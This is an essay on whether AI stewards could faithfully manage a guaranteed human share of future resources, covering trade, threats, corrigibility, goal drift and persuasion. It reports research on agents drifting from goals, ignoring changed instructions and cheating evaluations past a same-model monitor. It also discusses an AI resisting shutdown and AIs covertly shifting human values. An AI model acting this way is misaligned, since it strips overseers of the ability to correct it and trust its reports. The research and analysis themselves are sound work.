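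Some errors are harmless however hard a steward optimises. Let u be the owners' true utility and û the steward's version of it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε in any possible state. If x is the state the steward chooses and x* is the best one, then

u(x) ≥ û(x) − ε ≥ û(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the steward prefers x to x*. If ε is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the owners lose at most 0.04. One of Carlsmith's readers concluded that Goodhart problems come from bad generalisation. A disaster requires the steward's version of the values to be badly wrong somewhere, most likely in situations unlike those where anyone has checked it.

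### Trading with outsiders

Owners with linear values get only 1% of what is attainable even if their steward is perfect, so they have the most to gain from trade. In the Forethought essay on convergence and compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the possible gains with a millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has a tiny part of the world's wealth, but he could acquire most of these coins because their owners would rather have his money.

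The partial agreement the argument needs could be as small as one person in a million coming to hold the correct moral view and wanting to spend most of her resources on it. This minority could bargain with everyone else. For example, most people might want a comfortable, familiar utopia in the Milky Way, while a smaller group wants to fill the other galaxies with as much well-being as possible. If each group gets the region it cares about, both come close to their ideal future.

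The owners of a 1% share could do something similar. If they held a few star systems near Earth that outsiders valued highly, they might trade each one for a thousand remote systems. Differences in patience or attitudes to risk would create more opportunities to trade.

Two parties can also use the same resources for a hybrid good. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create beings that are both blissful and wise. In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning total control, worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, so each can expect 50. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least. If each side values that outcome at 60, both do better than they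 could expect to by fighting.

Deals of this kind are harder between parties with linear values, because each wants as much matter as possible arranged in one very specific way. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that similar values can make trade less rewarding. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, and no act of worship honours both. Either could probably strike a better deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment. Similarly, an AI that wants to create minds almost like ours may be a worse trading partner than one that only wants a particular kind of crystal. Having values close to ours would not make it generous if it wanted the same resources for slightly different minds.

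The price of a deal also depends on what the other side wants. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues for training AI systems to be risk-averse, because misaligned systems might then cooperate with people for payments of around ten cents a day. A system whose desire for more resources never diminishes would presumably charge far more.

Some trades that please both sides still lower fidelity, because the owners would reject them on reflection. In the discussion of strategy-stealing, Christiano accepted that people who care less about the long term will have less influence over it, and said this may give unaligned AI a one-time advantage. Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value if people would, on reflection, have given the long term much more weight. An owner might happily sell her claim to a distant galaxy for a more comfortable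 century, then regret it after a few decades of thought.

Enforcement is also a problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligent AI could make contracts binding and bargaining very easy. But distance would make it hard to know whether anyone was honouring those contracts. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Delegates from the edge would need 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions would take as long to travel back. If the inhabitants of a distant galaxy destroyed the inspectors sent to check on them, the other parties might never be able to prove it. Tomasik therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before anyone starts settling it. Such a deal would last only if the parties kept the same goals for billions of years, and he doubts that complex, learning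 systems could reliably do so.

### Competition for distant resources

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* presents a simple model of how a minority could end up with a large part of the universe. It divides the people who hold power into three types:

- Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. The model treats their values as the correct ones.
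- Rivals want just as much but for an incompatible purpose, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
- Easygoers want a good life in the Milky Way and care little about the rest.

Suppose somebody auctions off the resources of space. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies but ignore remote ones, which bodhisattvas and rivals then divide between them. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, with the same resources on average, the future achieves B/(R + B) of its possible value. The proportion of easygoers doesn't affect this fraction, so a few bodhisattvas could control most of the distant universe if they had few rivals.

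The expected result also depends on how many people hold power. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people is a bodhisattva and another 1 in 10,000 is a rival. A group of 100 randomly chosen powerholders will probably include neither, and the expected value is about 1%. With 10,000 powerholders it is about 43%. Beyond roughly 100,000 it levels off at 50%, because adding more people no longer changes the expected ratio between the two groups. The exact figures are very uncertain, since Forethought's estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million.

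Under a guaranteed share, the bidders would have unequal resources. Suppose humans with linear values own 1%, AI systems with incompatible values, also linear, own 4%, and AI systems content with a small part of the universe own the rest. If the first two groups bid for distant resources in proportion to what they own, the humans get 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 20%, of those resources. If the incompatible AI systems own the other 99%, the humans get only 1% and gain nothing from the auction. The humans' gain therefore depends almost entirely on how many powerful AI systems would be content with a small part of the universe.

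Distortion does even more harm here. If the owners' steward bids according to slightly wrong values, it is in effect a rival bidding with the owners' money. The owners could end up owning a fifth of the distant universe that contains almost nothing they wanted.

The share's owners can also trade with one another. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, even if each of them cares more about something personal. Suppose one unit spent on a personal project is worth 1 to its owner, while one unit spent on the shared cause is worth m, which is less than 1, to every owner. An owner who gives one unit alone gains only m, so she keeps it. If all N owners give one unit, each gains N × m, which is at least as good as private spending once N reaches 1/m. If m is one in a thousand and 10,000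 owners agree to give, each gains ten times what she gave up. A share with many owners could therefore do a lot of good even if none of them was particularly altruistic, provided they could make and keep an agreement.

Sharing power among more people can also improve how they think. A lone dictator may hear only from people who depend on him, whereas a few hundred powerholders with different outlooks can challenge one another. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from the first ten to a hundred people. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy everything, or who is reckless enough to threaten to. When the model includes such people and assumes that one of them acting alone could reduce all value to zero, adding powerholders stops helping at about 10,000. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that anyone could do this alone.

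### Threats

A trade makes both sides better off by their own standards, whereas a threat can leave its victim worse off whatever he does. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares deeply about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources for a purpose he considers worthless. Bob would have preferred a world without Alice either way, because the animals suffer if he refuses, and if he complies he loses resources he could have used for his own values.

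A guaranteed share protects Bob's property, but Alice can carry out her threat using only her own resources. Suppose Bob's values are linear and his 1% share produces 1% of the value of the best possible future, but a unit of resources spent on cruelty does ten times as much harm, by his standards, as a well-spent unit does good. If outsiders use 0.1% of the world's resources to carry out threats against people like him, the harm cancels everything his share achieves.

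Modest wants don't necessarily protect an owner either. Some people might weigh the bad parts of the world against the good and care only about the total. If they don't give the bad parts extra weight, and they think there is a limit to how good a future can be, Moorhouse and MacAskill still expect a mostly great outcome for them even if threats are carried out on a small scale. For people who count good and bad separately, the good in a well-run share soon reaches its limit, while the harm outside can keep growing until it outweighs that good. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked into threats in depth. They also note that little has been published on the subject, partly because discussing threats could encourage people to make them.

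Christiano lists value-sensitive bargaining as one way his strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Two parties with equal resources may fare differently in a negotiation because of what they care about. Most people care about the suffering of strangers, so they can be extorted with threats to cause it. Such threats would not work on an AI that only wants crystals, though it could still be threatened with losing them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that those with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

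Extortion is also hard to distinguish from consent, because an owner who gives in signs the transfer herself. The law could forbid anyone to transfer any part of the share, but that would also prevent most of the trades that make a small share more valuable. It might not stop extortion either, because Alice could use threats to make Bob change what his share is for while letting him keep the full 1%.

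Some researchers hope to make failed negotiations less harmful through safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how parties bargain that leave each party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. For example, Bob might convincingly commit to treating the destruction of some worthless tokens as seriously as cruelty to animals. Alice could then threaten the tokens instead, and no animals would suffer if the negotiation broke down. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test when AI models unwisely rule out such arrangements or fail to reason clearly about them. The results would matter to people who bargained through a steward, because a hasty commitment by the steward could close off these options before its owners had heard of them.

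## Whether the AI systems managing the share stay faithful

Owners who invest and bargain through a steward have to tell it what the share is for. They could write their purposes down, give the steward a learned model of their values, or instruct it to do whatever certain living people want. Any of these can fail even if the steward tries hard to follow its instructions.

### Rules, models and pointers

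Suppose the woman who inherited a farm sends her manager a list of rules. He must keep the hedges, spray nothing and leave the pond alone. Anyone can read these rules and a court could enforce them, but they don't cover cases she didn't foresee. If a new disease will kill the hedges unless he sprays them, the manager has to choose between obeying the rule and saving the habitat. A written specification for a share that lasts thousands of years would omit far more of these cases, and the omissions would matter more the harder the steward optimised.

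A learned model of a person's wishes copes better with surprises than a list of rules does. A manager might study an owner's letters and past decisions until he could predict what she would want done about diseased hedges. However, nobody can read a learned model the way they read a list of rules, and its predictions are least reliable in situations unlike any she has faced. If the manager treats the model as final, he has no reason to ask her anything.

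For this reason Christiano thinks estimating a person's values and then optimising the estimate is much worse than aiming at what the person wants. He has described how a system built to do the second could slip into the first by accident. One part of the system looks up what the user wants and receives a description of her values. It then works out which behaviour would be best according to that description. Both steps look harmless, but the behaviour now depends on the description rather than on her, so she can no longer correct it. He would prefer an AI that gets into a good position to influence the world and asks her later what she wants.

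That amounts to giving the steward a pointer, the instruction "do what this woman wants", while the complicated details of what she wants stay in her head. But Christiano points out that this is a simple description of human values only if you "actually have the human in hand". If she dies or nobody can reach her, the steward has to rely on her old letters or its own estimate of what she would have said, and its guidance then has the weaknesses of whichever it uses. A pointer also stops protecting her original values if somebody changes what she wants.

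Christiano raised the point about pointers while discussing conflict. An AI that wants only paperclips can threaten to release a plague, but an AI that needs living humans to tell it what to do has more to lose from a plague. The guarantee prevents anyone from seizing the share, but it doesn't prevent people from dying. Within a century or so, most of those who agreed to the settlement could be dead. Christiano thinks putting some people in cold storage and reviving them later would be workable, although he expects most people would be very unhappy with a world that made this necessary.

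Owners would probably combine the three methods. They might write firm rules against a few irreversible acts, let the steward use a learned model for everyday decisions, and require it to consult living people about major ones. They would still have to decide what the steward should do when the people it consults are wrong.

### Dai and Christiano on the owner's mistakes

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that a corrigible AI preserves its user's mistakes. People plan badly compared with an ideal strategist who shares their goals, so an AI that respects their errors will do much worse than one that understands their goals and plans for them directly, especially if unaligned AI systems are looking for errors to exploit. Dai called this a fundamental tension between corrigibility and long-term success.

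He gave the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. He can see that his opponent is taking up better positions, but not how to do the same. His only remedy is to let an AI of his own choose every move, and it will play to win regardless of what he might have preferred along the way.

Christiano replied that a corrigible AI should serve its user's short-term preferences on reflection. By "short-term" he means preferences about the near future, such as staying in control, being well informed and gaining resources. On reflection, the user's preferences may differ from what she would say if asked today. Suppose an owner tells her steward to keep her in control of a company. Clever managers could leave her with a grand title and no power without her noticing, so the steward has to judge whether she is in control by the standard she would apply if she understood the situation.

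This reading lets a steward use strategies its owner could never have thought of, and leaves her to decide later what the resources are for. If she expects her rivals' resources to prove more useful than the ones her steward is collecting, the steward should, by her own judgment, do what the rivals are doing.

Dai thought the meaning of "short-term preferences" had shifted. Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An AI limited to such wishes might be safe, but it could hardly compete with a superhuman planner. Dai suspected that Christiano relied on narrow preferences when arguing for safety and broad ones when arguing for competitiveness. Christiano answered that the narrow designs were steps in training a more capable system and that nobody would deploy them on their own. He apologised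 for having used the terms inconsistently in one earlier post.

Dai and Christiano also discussed corrigibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute originally used "corrigible" for an AI that cooperates when its makers try to shut it down or change its preferences. Dai noted that an AI serving the preferences its user would have on reflection might conclude that she would want it to keep running, and then resist when she tried to shut it down. Christiano agreed that serving someone's preferences on reflection is different from being corrigible. He suggested that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a safety margin, even where they wouldn't choose it on reflection. But he expected that if a well-calibrated AI that understood people decided against being corrigible, it would be right on average.

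If owners can't undo an AI's mistakes, it isn't enough for the AI to be right on average. Dai added that the AI might learn the wrong way to reflect, or start from an inaccurate picture of a person's mind, and then confidently reach a conclusion that person would never have reached. Christiano accepted that the AI would still have to be trying to do the right thing, and he thought the main way the plan could fail was if it wasn't trying.

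A guaranteed share weakens part of Dai's objection. He worried that people competing with unaligned AI would lose influence because their own systems wait for instructions. The owners of a guaranteed 1% keep it however slowly their steward moves, so they can use one that explains its plans and stops when told to. They may miss some profitable trades, but they can reduce the danger of bad ones by making the steward wait a few years before it signs anything irreversible. The guarantee doesn't protect them from their own errors, however, because an obedient and highly capable steward will thoroughly carry out even a request they would regret on reflection.

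### How a purpose could last

Human institutions drift partly because their members die and their successors read the founding documents differently. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, would remove much of this problem. They claim that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of a wide variety of values, and to build institutions that would probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

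The argument that these AI systems could stay faithful starts from the fact that people can copy digital information exactly. A steward that runs on a computer need not age, and its replacement can be the same program on a new machine. Copies pick up errors, but error correction can make these extremely rare. Suppose an institution keeps seven copies of a file containing eight billion bits. Once a year it compares them and restores each bit to the value that most of the copies have. If each bit in each copy has a one in a million chance of flipping during the year, independently of the rest, a restored bit is wrong only when at least four of its seven copies flip, which has a chance of about 35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴, or 3.5 × 10⁻²³. Over a million years, the chance of even one wrong bit anywhere in the file is less than one in three million. Storing the copies far apart would also protect them against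 local disasters.

Error correction protects the steward's file against accidental damage, but not its goals against changes that come from learning. In present-day AI systems, whatever goals they have are spread through the same billions of numbers as their knowledge, so training that adds knowledge can also change their goals. If the steward's goals were stored in a separate file, error correction could preserve them while the steward learned freely. The owners could prevent the steward from learning, but it would soon be out of date.

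Finnveden and colleagues address this problem too, by proposing that the institution preserve reference minds. A reference mind is an unaltered copy of a trusted mind, such as an early version of the steward or, if the technology ever exists, a digital emulation of a human brain. Whenever the working steward met a hard question or wanted to approve a successor, the institution would start the reference mind from its saved state and ask for its judgement. The reference mind never drifts because each consultation begins from the same state.

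Reference minds would partly solve Christiano's problem, since the steward would always have someone to ask. But these minds would still depend on others for information. A person whose brain was scanned in 2100 would need a long briefing before she could judge a proposal from the year 12,000. Whoever wrote the briefing could slant it, and she would have few independent ways to check. Consulting a thousand copies of her wouldn't help much, because they would all read the same briefing with the same blind spots.

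### A hundred replacements

Most owners will want a steward that learns, or at least one they can replace with something better. Suppose each replacement independently has a 99% chance of preserving the share's purpose, and that a failure is permanent. The chance that the purpose is still intact after 100 replacements is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Checks by the owners help a great deal. If p is the chance that a replacement goes wrong and c is the fraction of failures that the checks catch in time, the chance of making n replacements without an uncaught failure is (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ. With p at 1% and c at 90%, one replacement in a thousand goes wrong uncaught, and the chance of making 100 replacements without an uncaught failure rises to about 90%.

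| Replacements that go wrong unnoticed | No failure in 100 | No failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

A hundred replacements of the AI systems managing the share would span a thousand years at one per decade, but only fifty years at one every six months, which is closer to the present pace of AI development.

The owners could reach the bottom row by adding independent checks. Three that each catch 90% of failures would together miss one in a thousand, leaving one bad replacement in 100,000. But the checks are unlikely to be independent if they use similar AI systems, or if the same people designed them. If 5% of failures are of a kind that none of the three checks can detect, the chance of getting through 1,000 replacements without a bad one falls from 99% to about 60%, and more checks of the same kind would hardly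 improve it.

Correlation between replacement failures can both help and hurt the owners. Suppose their method of replacing stewards is equally likely to be perfect or to fail 2% of the time. The average failure rate is still 1%, but the chance of getting through 100 replacements without a failure is about 57%, compared with 37% if failures were independent, because the failures are concentrated in the case where the method is bad. However, owners who split the share among ten stewards and replace them all by the same method could lose all ten together.

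The assumption that failures are permanent also matters. Suppose each replacement of a faithful steward has a 1% chance of producing an unfaithful one, and each replacement of an unfaithful steward has a probability r of producing a faithful one. In the long run, the steward is faithful r/(r + 0.01) of the time, which is about 91% if r is 10% but only half if r is 1%. An unfaithful steward might well reduce r if it trains its own successor or chooses who inspects it. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, by treating its own record as an example of good work.

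### Goal drift in AI agents

Researchers have begun to test how well AI agents keep to a goal over a long task, and whether an agent that takes over from another corrects the earlier agent's errors. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage portfolios in a simulated stock market. They gave each agent a standing instruction either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent then received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal, but none contained a direct instruction to change goals.

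Arike and colleagues recorded what fraction of its budget an agent spent in line with its goal, with and without pressure to do otherwise. The drift score was the drop under pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. They ran four models from 2024 with 20 random variations each. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

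In a harder test, closer to a steward's work, the agent had to pursue one goal temporarily as a step towards its main goal, then switch back. An owner might tell a steward to build up a fund before spending it on her purposes, for example. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary phase. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never made purchases that served the wrong goal in 240 runs, even when the temporary phase lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Its only lapse was a slight failure to sell shares left over from the temporary phase. Across the models, agents were worse at undoing old investments than at choosing new ones.

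Arike and colleagues then tried to find the cause of the drift. When they replaced the record of the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same length, agents drifted much less, so length alone doesn't explain it. When they filled the record with examples of the agent replying with nonsense, drift grew with the number of examples. This suggests that agents copy the patterns in their own record. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

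*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found almost no drift in the original test, a large improvement in about a year. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other new models kept to the profit goal for all 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when one model takes over from another. They let the older GPT-4o mini run for 30 steps, during which it drifted, and then had a newer model continue for ten more with the same instructions and the full record. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no drift on their own, adopted the older model's drift and usually added to it. Models that reason at length before acting resisted better, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently.

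After a long temporary phase run by the older model, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the right goal within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the goal and invested new money correctly but failed to sell what their predecessor had bought. In the succession calculation, many of these models had a low r even though p was close to zero. A steward that takes over a share will also inherit thousands of commitments, and it may find it easier to add good projects than to close bad ones.

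Some models also kept pursuing their old goal after their instructions changed. Menon and colleagues told agents to maximise profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their standing instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on maximising profit. It isn't clear whether they missed the change or gave more weight to the record of their earlier actions. The version of Sonnet that reasons at length usually adopted the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models did so immediately. An owner who relies on an AI steward to accept correction needs it to switch goals as these models did.

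A simpler test of obedience would not have identified the unreliable models. Menon and colleagues gave each agent a user instruction that contradicted its standing instructions and recorded which it followed. Qwen3-235B came third, behind the two GPT-5 models, yet it drifted in several of the longer simulations. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal after a takeover only when the prompt explicitly said that it had to use the whole budget, including the shares it already held. A second simulation, set in an emergency room, showed that inherited drift depended heavily on the setting, so the exact rates from the stock market simulation probably won't apply to other work.

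AI agents also drift more readily in some directions than in others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a series of 12 programming tasks and a written rule to follow throughout. Some rules favoured security or privacy, and others favoured efficiency, convenience or usefulness. In half the experiments, the code comments contained arguments against the rule. Each agent did ten runs of each experiment.

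When code comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini increasingly broke a rule that put efficiency ahead of security, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It rarely drifted from security towards efficiency. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up rules that conflicted with privacy, but only under pressure. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy and stopped anonymising personal data when comments described the data as useful. Saebo and colleagues point out that anyone who can edit the code could exploit these tendencies, for example by inventing a security problem. They acknowledge that the codebases were small and the choices somewhat contrived.

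For a steward, this pattern means that errors may push its values the same way at every replacement. That would be a problem even if many people welcomed some of the results, such as an agent refusing to put passwords in its code. Suppose each replacement moves the steward's values by one unit. If the directions are random, many of the moves cancel, and after 100 replacements the steward is typically about 10 units from where it began. If every move is towards the values that AI companies favour in training, it is 100 units away. If the owners' loss grows with the square of the distance, as it does near a smooth peak, they lose 100 times as much in the second case.

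These experiments lasted dozens of steps and tested goals that agents had received in a prompt, while a steward would work for years with goals that came partly from its training. Companies have since released more capable models, but greater capability may not be enough to prevent drift. In the tests by Menon and colleagues, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the goal on their own but adopted a weaker model's drift away from it.

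### AI systems that correct other AI systems

If people had to check every replacement themselves, they would soon fall behind. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI systems could help correct other AI systems. It covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery of users and exploiting a proxy for what the user wants. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train the fault out of a small language model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

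The agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five public tests at once. Their score was a geometric mean, which works like the product model of value because a method scored zero overall if it left even one test result unimproved. The agents never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues also kept another test secret from them and rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

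On the secret test, the top-scoring method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model. The methods chosen for further study also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they improved behaviour in almost all of the longer simulated conversations that probed for each fault. Twenty-eight human researchers also had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours' work. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so owners could afford a lot of checking.

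In a small example of succession, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model had alignment scores close to those of the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released, though the comparison covers only the ten failures in the study.

The researchers also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated the tests, or hid a step that broke the rules. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the researchers detected. The monitor that inspected the agents' code ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and could have missed tricks that the agents also didn't recognise as cheating.

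This work could raise c for a steward's faults that people already know how to measure, such as lying about accounts. It helps much less with a steward that reports honestly but is slightly wrong about what its owners would want on reflection. No public test includes the right answers to that question, and the owners may not know them either.

### Native American trust accounts

People have relied on much more powerful trustees before, sometimes with poor results. Under an 1887 law, the United States divided much tribal land into plots for individual Native Americans. The government held many of these plots in trust and leased them out for uses such as grazing and oil drilling. It owed the owners the income and a proper account of it.

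Early in the twentieth century, official commissions decided which Native American owners were competent to manage their land. Those judged competent received full title, but poverty and lack of credit forced many to sell. The Department of the Interior knew that about 95% of this land would end up with white buyers. The government kept leasing out the others' plots, often to people outside the tribe, and many of these owners never received the income.

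In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker and treasurer of the Blackfeet Tribe, and other account holders filed a class action against the Departments of the Interior and the Treasury. They argued that the government had mismanaged the trust and could not properly account for the money. The parties settled the case, by then called *Cobell v. Salazar*, in 2009, and the government approved the $3.4 billion agreement the following year. Of this, $1.9 billion was to buy land from willing sellers and return it to the tribes. Generations of inheritance had split the plots into nearly three million fractional interests, owned by about 243,000 people. The remaining $1.5 billion, mostly compensation for account holders, came to about $3,000 each for 500,000 people, before fees.

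The case shows that a beneficiary's legal right can survive for a century while the trustee fails to deliver what it owes. But one notorious example can't show how often trustees fail, and this one differs from a guaranteed share in several ways. The government imposed the trust on its beneficiaries and had political reasons to neglect them. An AI steward could keep complete records with almost no effort, which would prevent much of the confusion about who was owed what. And Cobell could sue her trustee in an independent court, whereas the owners of a share might find that every court able to understand their steward's work was run by AI.

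The loss was also different because it was mostly diversion, which good records can reveal more easily than distortion. Cobell and the government disagreed about how much money was missing, but nobody needed a theory of human values to know that the income from a lease belonged to the owner of the land.

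## Manipulation of the people who own the share

Elouise Cobell and the other account holders knew what they wanted from their trustee, so a perfectly obedient trustee would have solved their problem. But obedience doesn't help an owner whose wishes somebody else has changed, because her trustee will carry out the new wishes as faithfully as the old ones.

Suppose the woman who wants her farm to stay a habitat for birds meets a property developer's agent. Over a winter of long conversations, he convinces her that a lakeside resort would do more for wildlife than hedges and a pond. At her written request, her manager digs up the hedges. The change serves her if the agent told her the truth and she would have reached the same view after careful thought. But if he didn't tell her what resorts do to nesting birds, she has lost the habitat even though she consented in writing.

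*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction from earlier research between rational persuasion, which uses reason and sound arguments, and manipulation, which misrepresents facts or exploits people's biases. Much real influence falls between the two. The agent could say only true things about resorts and still mislead her by choosing which ones to mention. Owners' values can also change without anyone intending it, but a party that tries to change them can choose when to act, which arguments to use and which owners to approach.

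### Two problems with persuasion

Christiano lists persuasion twice among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. The first problem is that persuasion gives rivals an extra point of attack. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has that goal built in, but a steward that follows its owner's wishes can also be misdirected through her, so a rival who can't corrupt the steward can try to persuade the owner instead. This would be a weakness even if her rivals argued no better than she did. The weakness comes with flexible influence, because an owner who hasn't yet decided what to use her resources for is open to suggestions.

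The second problem, asymmetric persuasion, is that some values are easier to argue for than others. Someone who wants as many happy minds as possible can state the goal in a sentence and use it to answer almost any question. But someone who cares about friendship, wilderness, fairness and variety can't say exactly how much each one counts, and she may sound inconsistent when she makes exceptions. Giving both sides equally good AI advocates wouldn't remove this advantage.

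Even a small advantage could matter over a long time. If everyone starts with subtle values, and in each decade 2% of owners with subtle values switch to simple ones while 1% of those with simple values switch back, nearly two thirds of owners will hold simple values after a thousand years. It is uncertain whether simple values have this advantage. Many people reject a simple moral theory once they see where it leads, and Yudkowsky's example of one excellent experience repeated forever is a strong argument against some of these theories. The persuasion experiments described below don't compare simple values with subtle ones.

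Keeping outsiders away from the owners would deal with the first problem but not the second, because the owners could still persuade one another to adopt simple values.

### Spreading values in the open

In *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024), Katja Grace points out that an AI with unusual values could promote them even if it were too weak to take over the world. Writers on AI risk often imagine such an AI hiding its values until it is strong enough to take over. Grace's AI could instead write essays or make videos, and if it already talked to billions of people every day, it could quietly take its values for granted or hint that admired people shared them. Her example is an AI that wants red vertical stripes near the letter X. It might put them on a flag for a cause that was likely to spread, or coin a slang word for things that happen near red stripes.

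Grace argues that an AI could benefit from partial success, since taking over 1% of the world might give it about 1% of the future in expectation. It therefore has no obvious reason to prefer a slim chance of getting everything. An AI that campaigns openly is easier to notice than one that schemes. But people might then face many powerful attempts to change their values well before any AI could take over, and at worst they could lose everything of value as a result.

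Her argument applies particularly well to a guaranteed share, because the guarantee rules out force and leaves persuasion as one of the few ways to influence what happens inside the share. Also, 1% of the world is the sort of partial prize she has in mind.

Grace limits her claim to superficial values, which are things people want for the sake of something else or because of their circumstances. Fashions in moustaches and family size have changed a great deal, while deep human values have arguably stayed the same. Owners who came to like red stripes would lose very little. Grace also imagines an AI that, to satisfy its own obscure urges, gradually changes the symbols people use to communicate. If people still enjoyed communicating, both they and the AI might gain.

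A reader of *Partial value takeover without world takeover* replied that the danger depends on how "grabby" an AI's values are. An AI that is content with plenty of red stripes can coexist with people who want other things, but one that wants every human to spend all their time making stripes cannot. Even a superficial change in the owners' tastes can do permanent damage if they sell something irreplaceable before their tastes change back.

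### Why outside systems would bother

Even if humans own only 1% of the world's resources, outsiders may have reason to care what they think. An outsider that wants a star system near Earth can buy it for less if the owners undervalue it. The outsider might also persuade them to give their resources away. In the discussion of his post, Christiano said he was particularly concerned about people giving resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

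Outsiders might also want the owners' votes, if humans still had a say in wider institutions, or they might care how the owners use their share. An AI that objects to farming animals, or to how people treat digital minds, could want to change life inside the share even if it gained nothing by doing so.

The strength of these motives depends on how much an outsider already has. Winning over all of a 1% share would increase the resources of an outsider that controls half the world by only 2%, while one that controls 0.1% of the world would end up with eleven times what it had before. Small, ambitious outsiders may therefore be more interested in winning over the owners than the dominant powers are.

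The cost of persuasion also matters, because cheap persuasion can make it profitable to manipulate even owners who receive little. If the share yields £1 trillion a year for eight billion owners, each receives £125. An outsider who spends 10p on a conversation that redirects 1% of one owner's income from the share for a year gains £1.25, so it would be worth approaching every owner.

How much an outsider can gain depends on how the owners make decisions. Suppose they choose the share's purpose by majority vote, and 46% already support a change the outsider wants. If the outsider persuades another 5%, the change passes and applies to the whole share. If each owner controlled an equal part of the share separately, the same campaign would redirect only 5% of it. The first case is distortion, and the second is closer to diversion. Owners who act together can pay for shared causes that none of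 them would fund alone, but they give outsiders a single decision to influence.

An outsider has no motive to persuade the owners if it doesn't care what happens inside the share, can't acquire anything from it, and the owners have no influence elsewhere. An AI that wants only to live comfortably in a small part of the Milky Way might meet all these conditions. Owners could make these conditions more common by giving up their votes on outside matters and, though it would be a greater sacrifice, by giving up trade.

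### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 written conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

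The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically each held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. Another group came from a tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people competed to be the most persuasive.

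| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | Extra points AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
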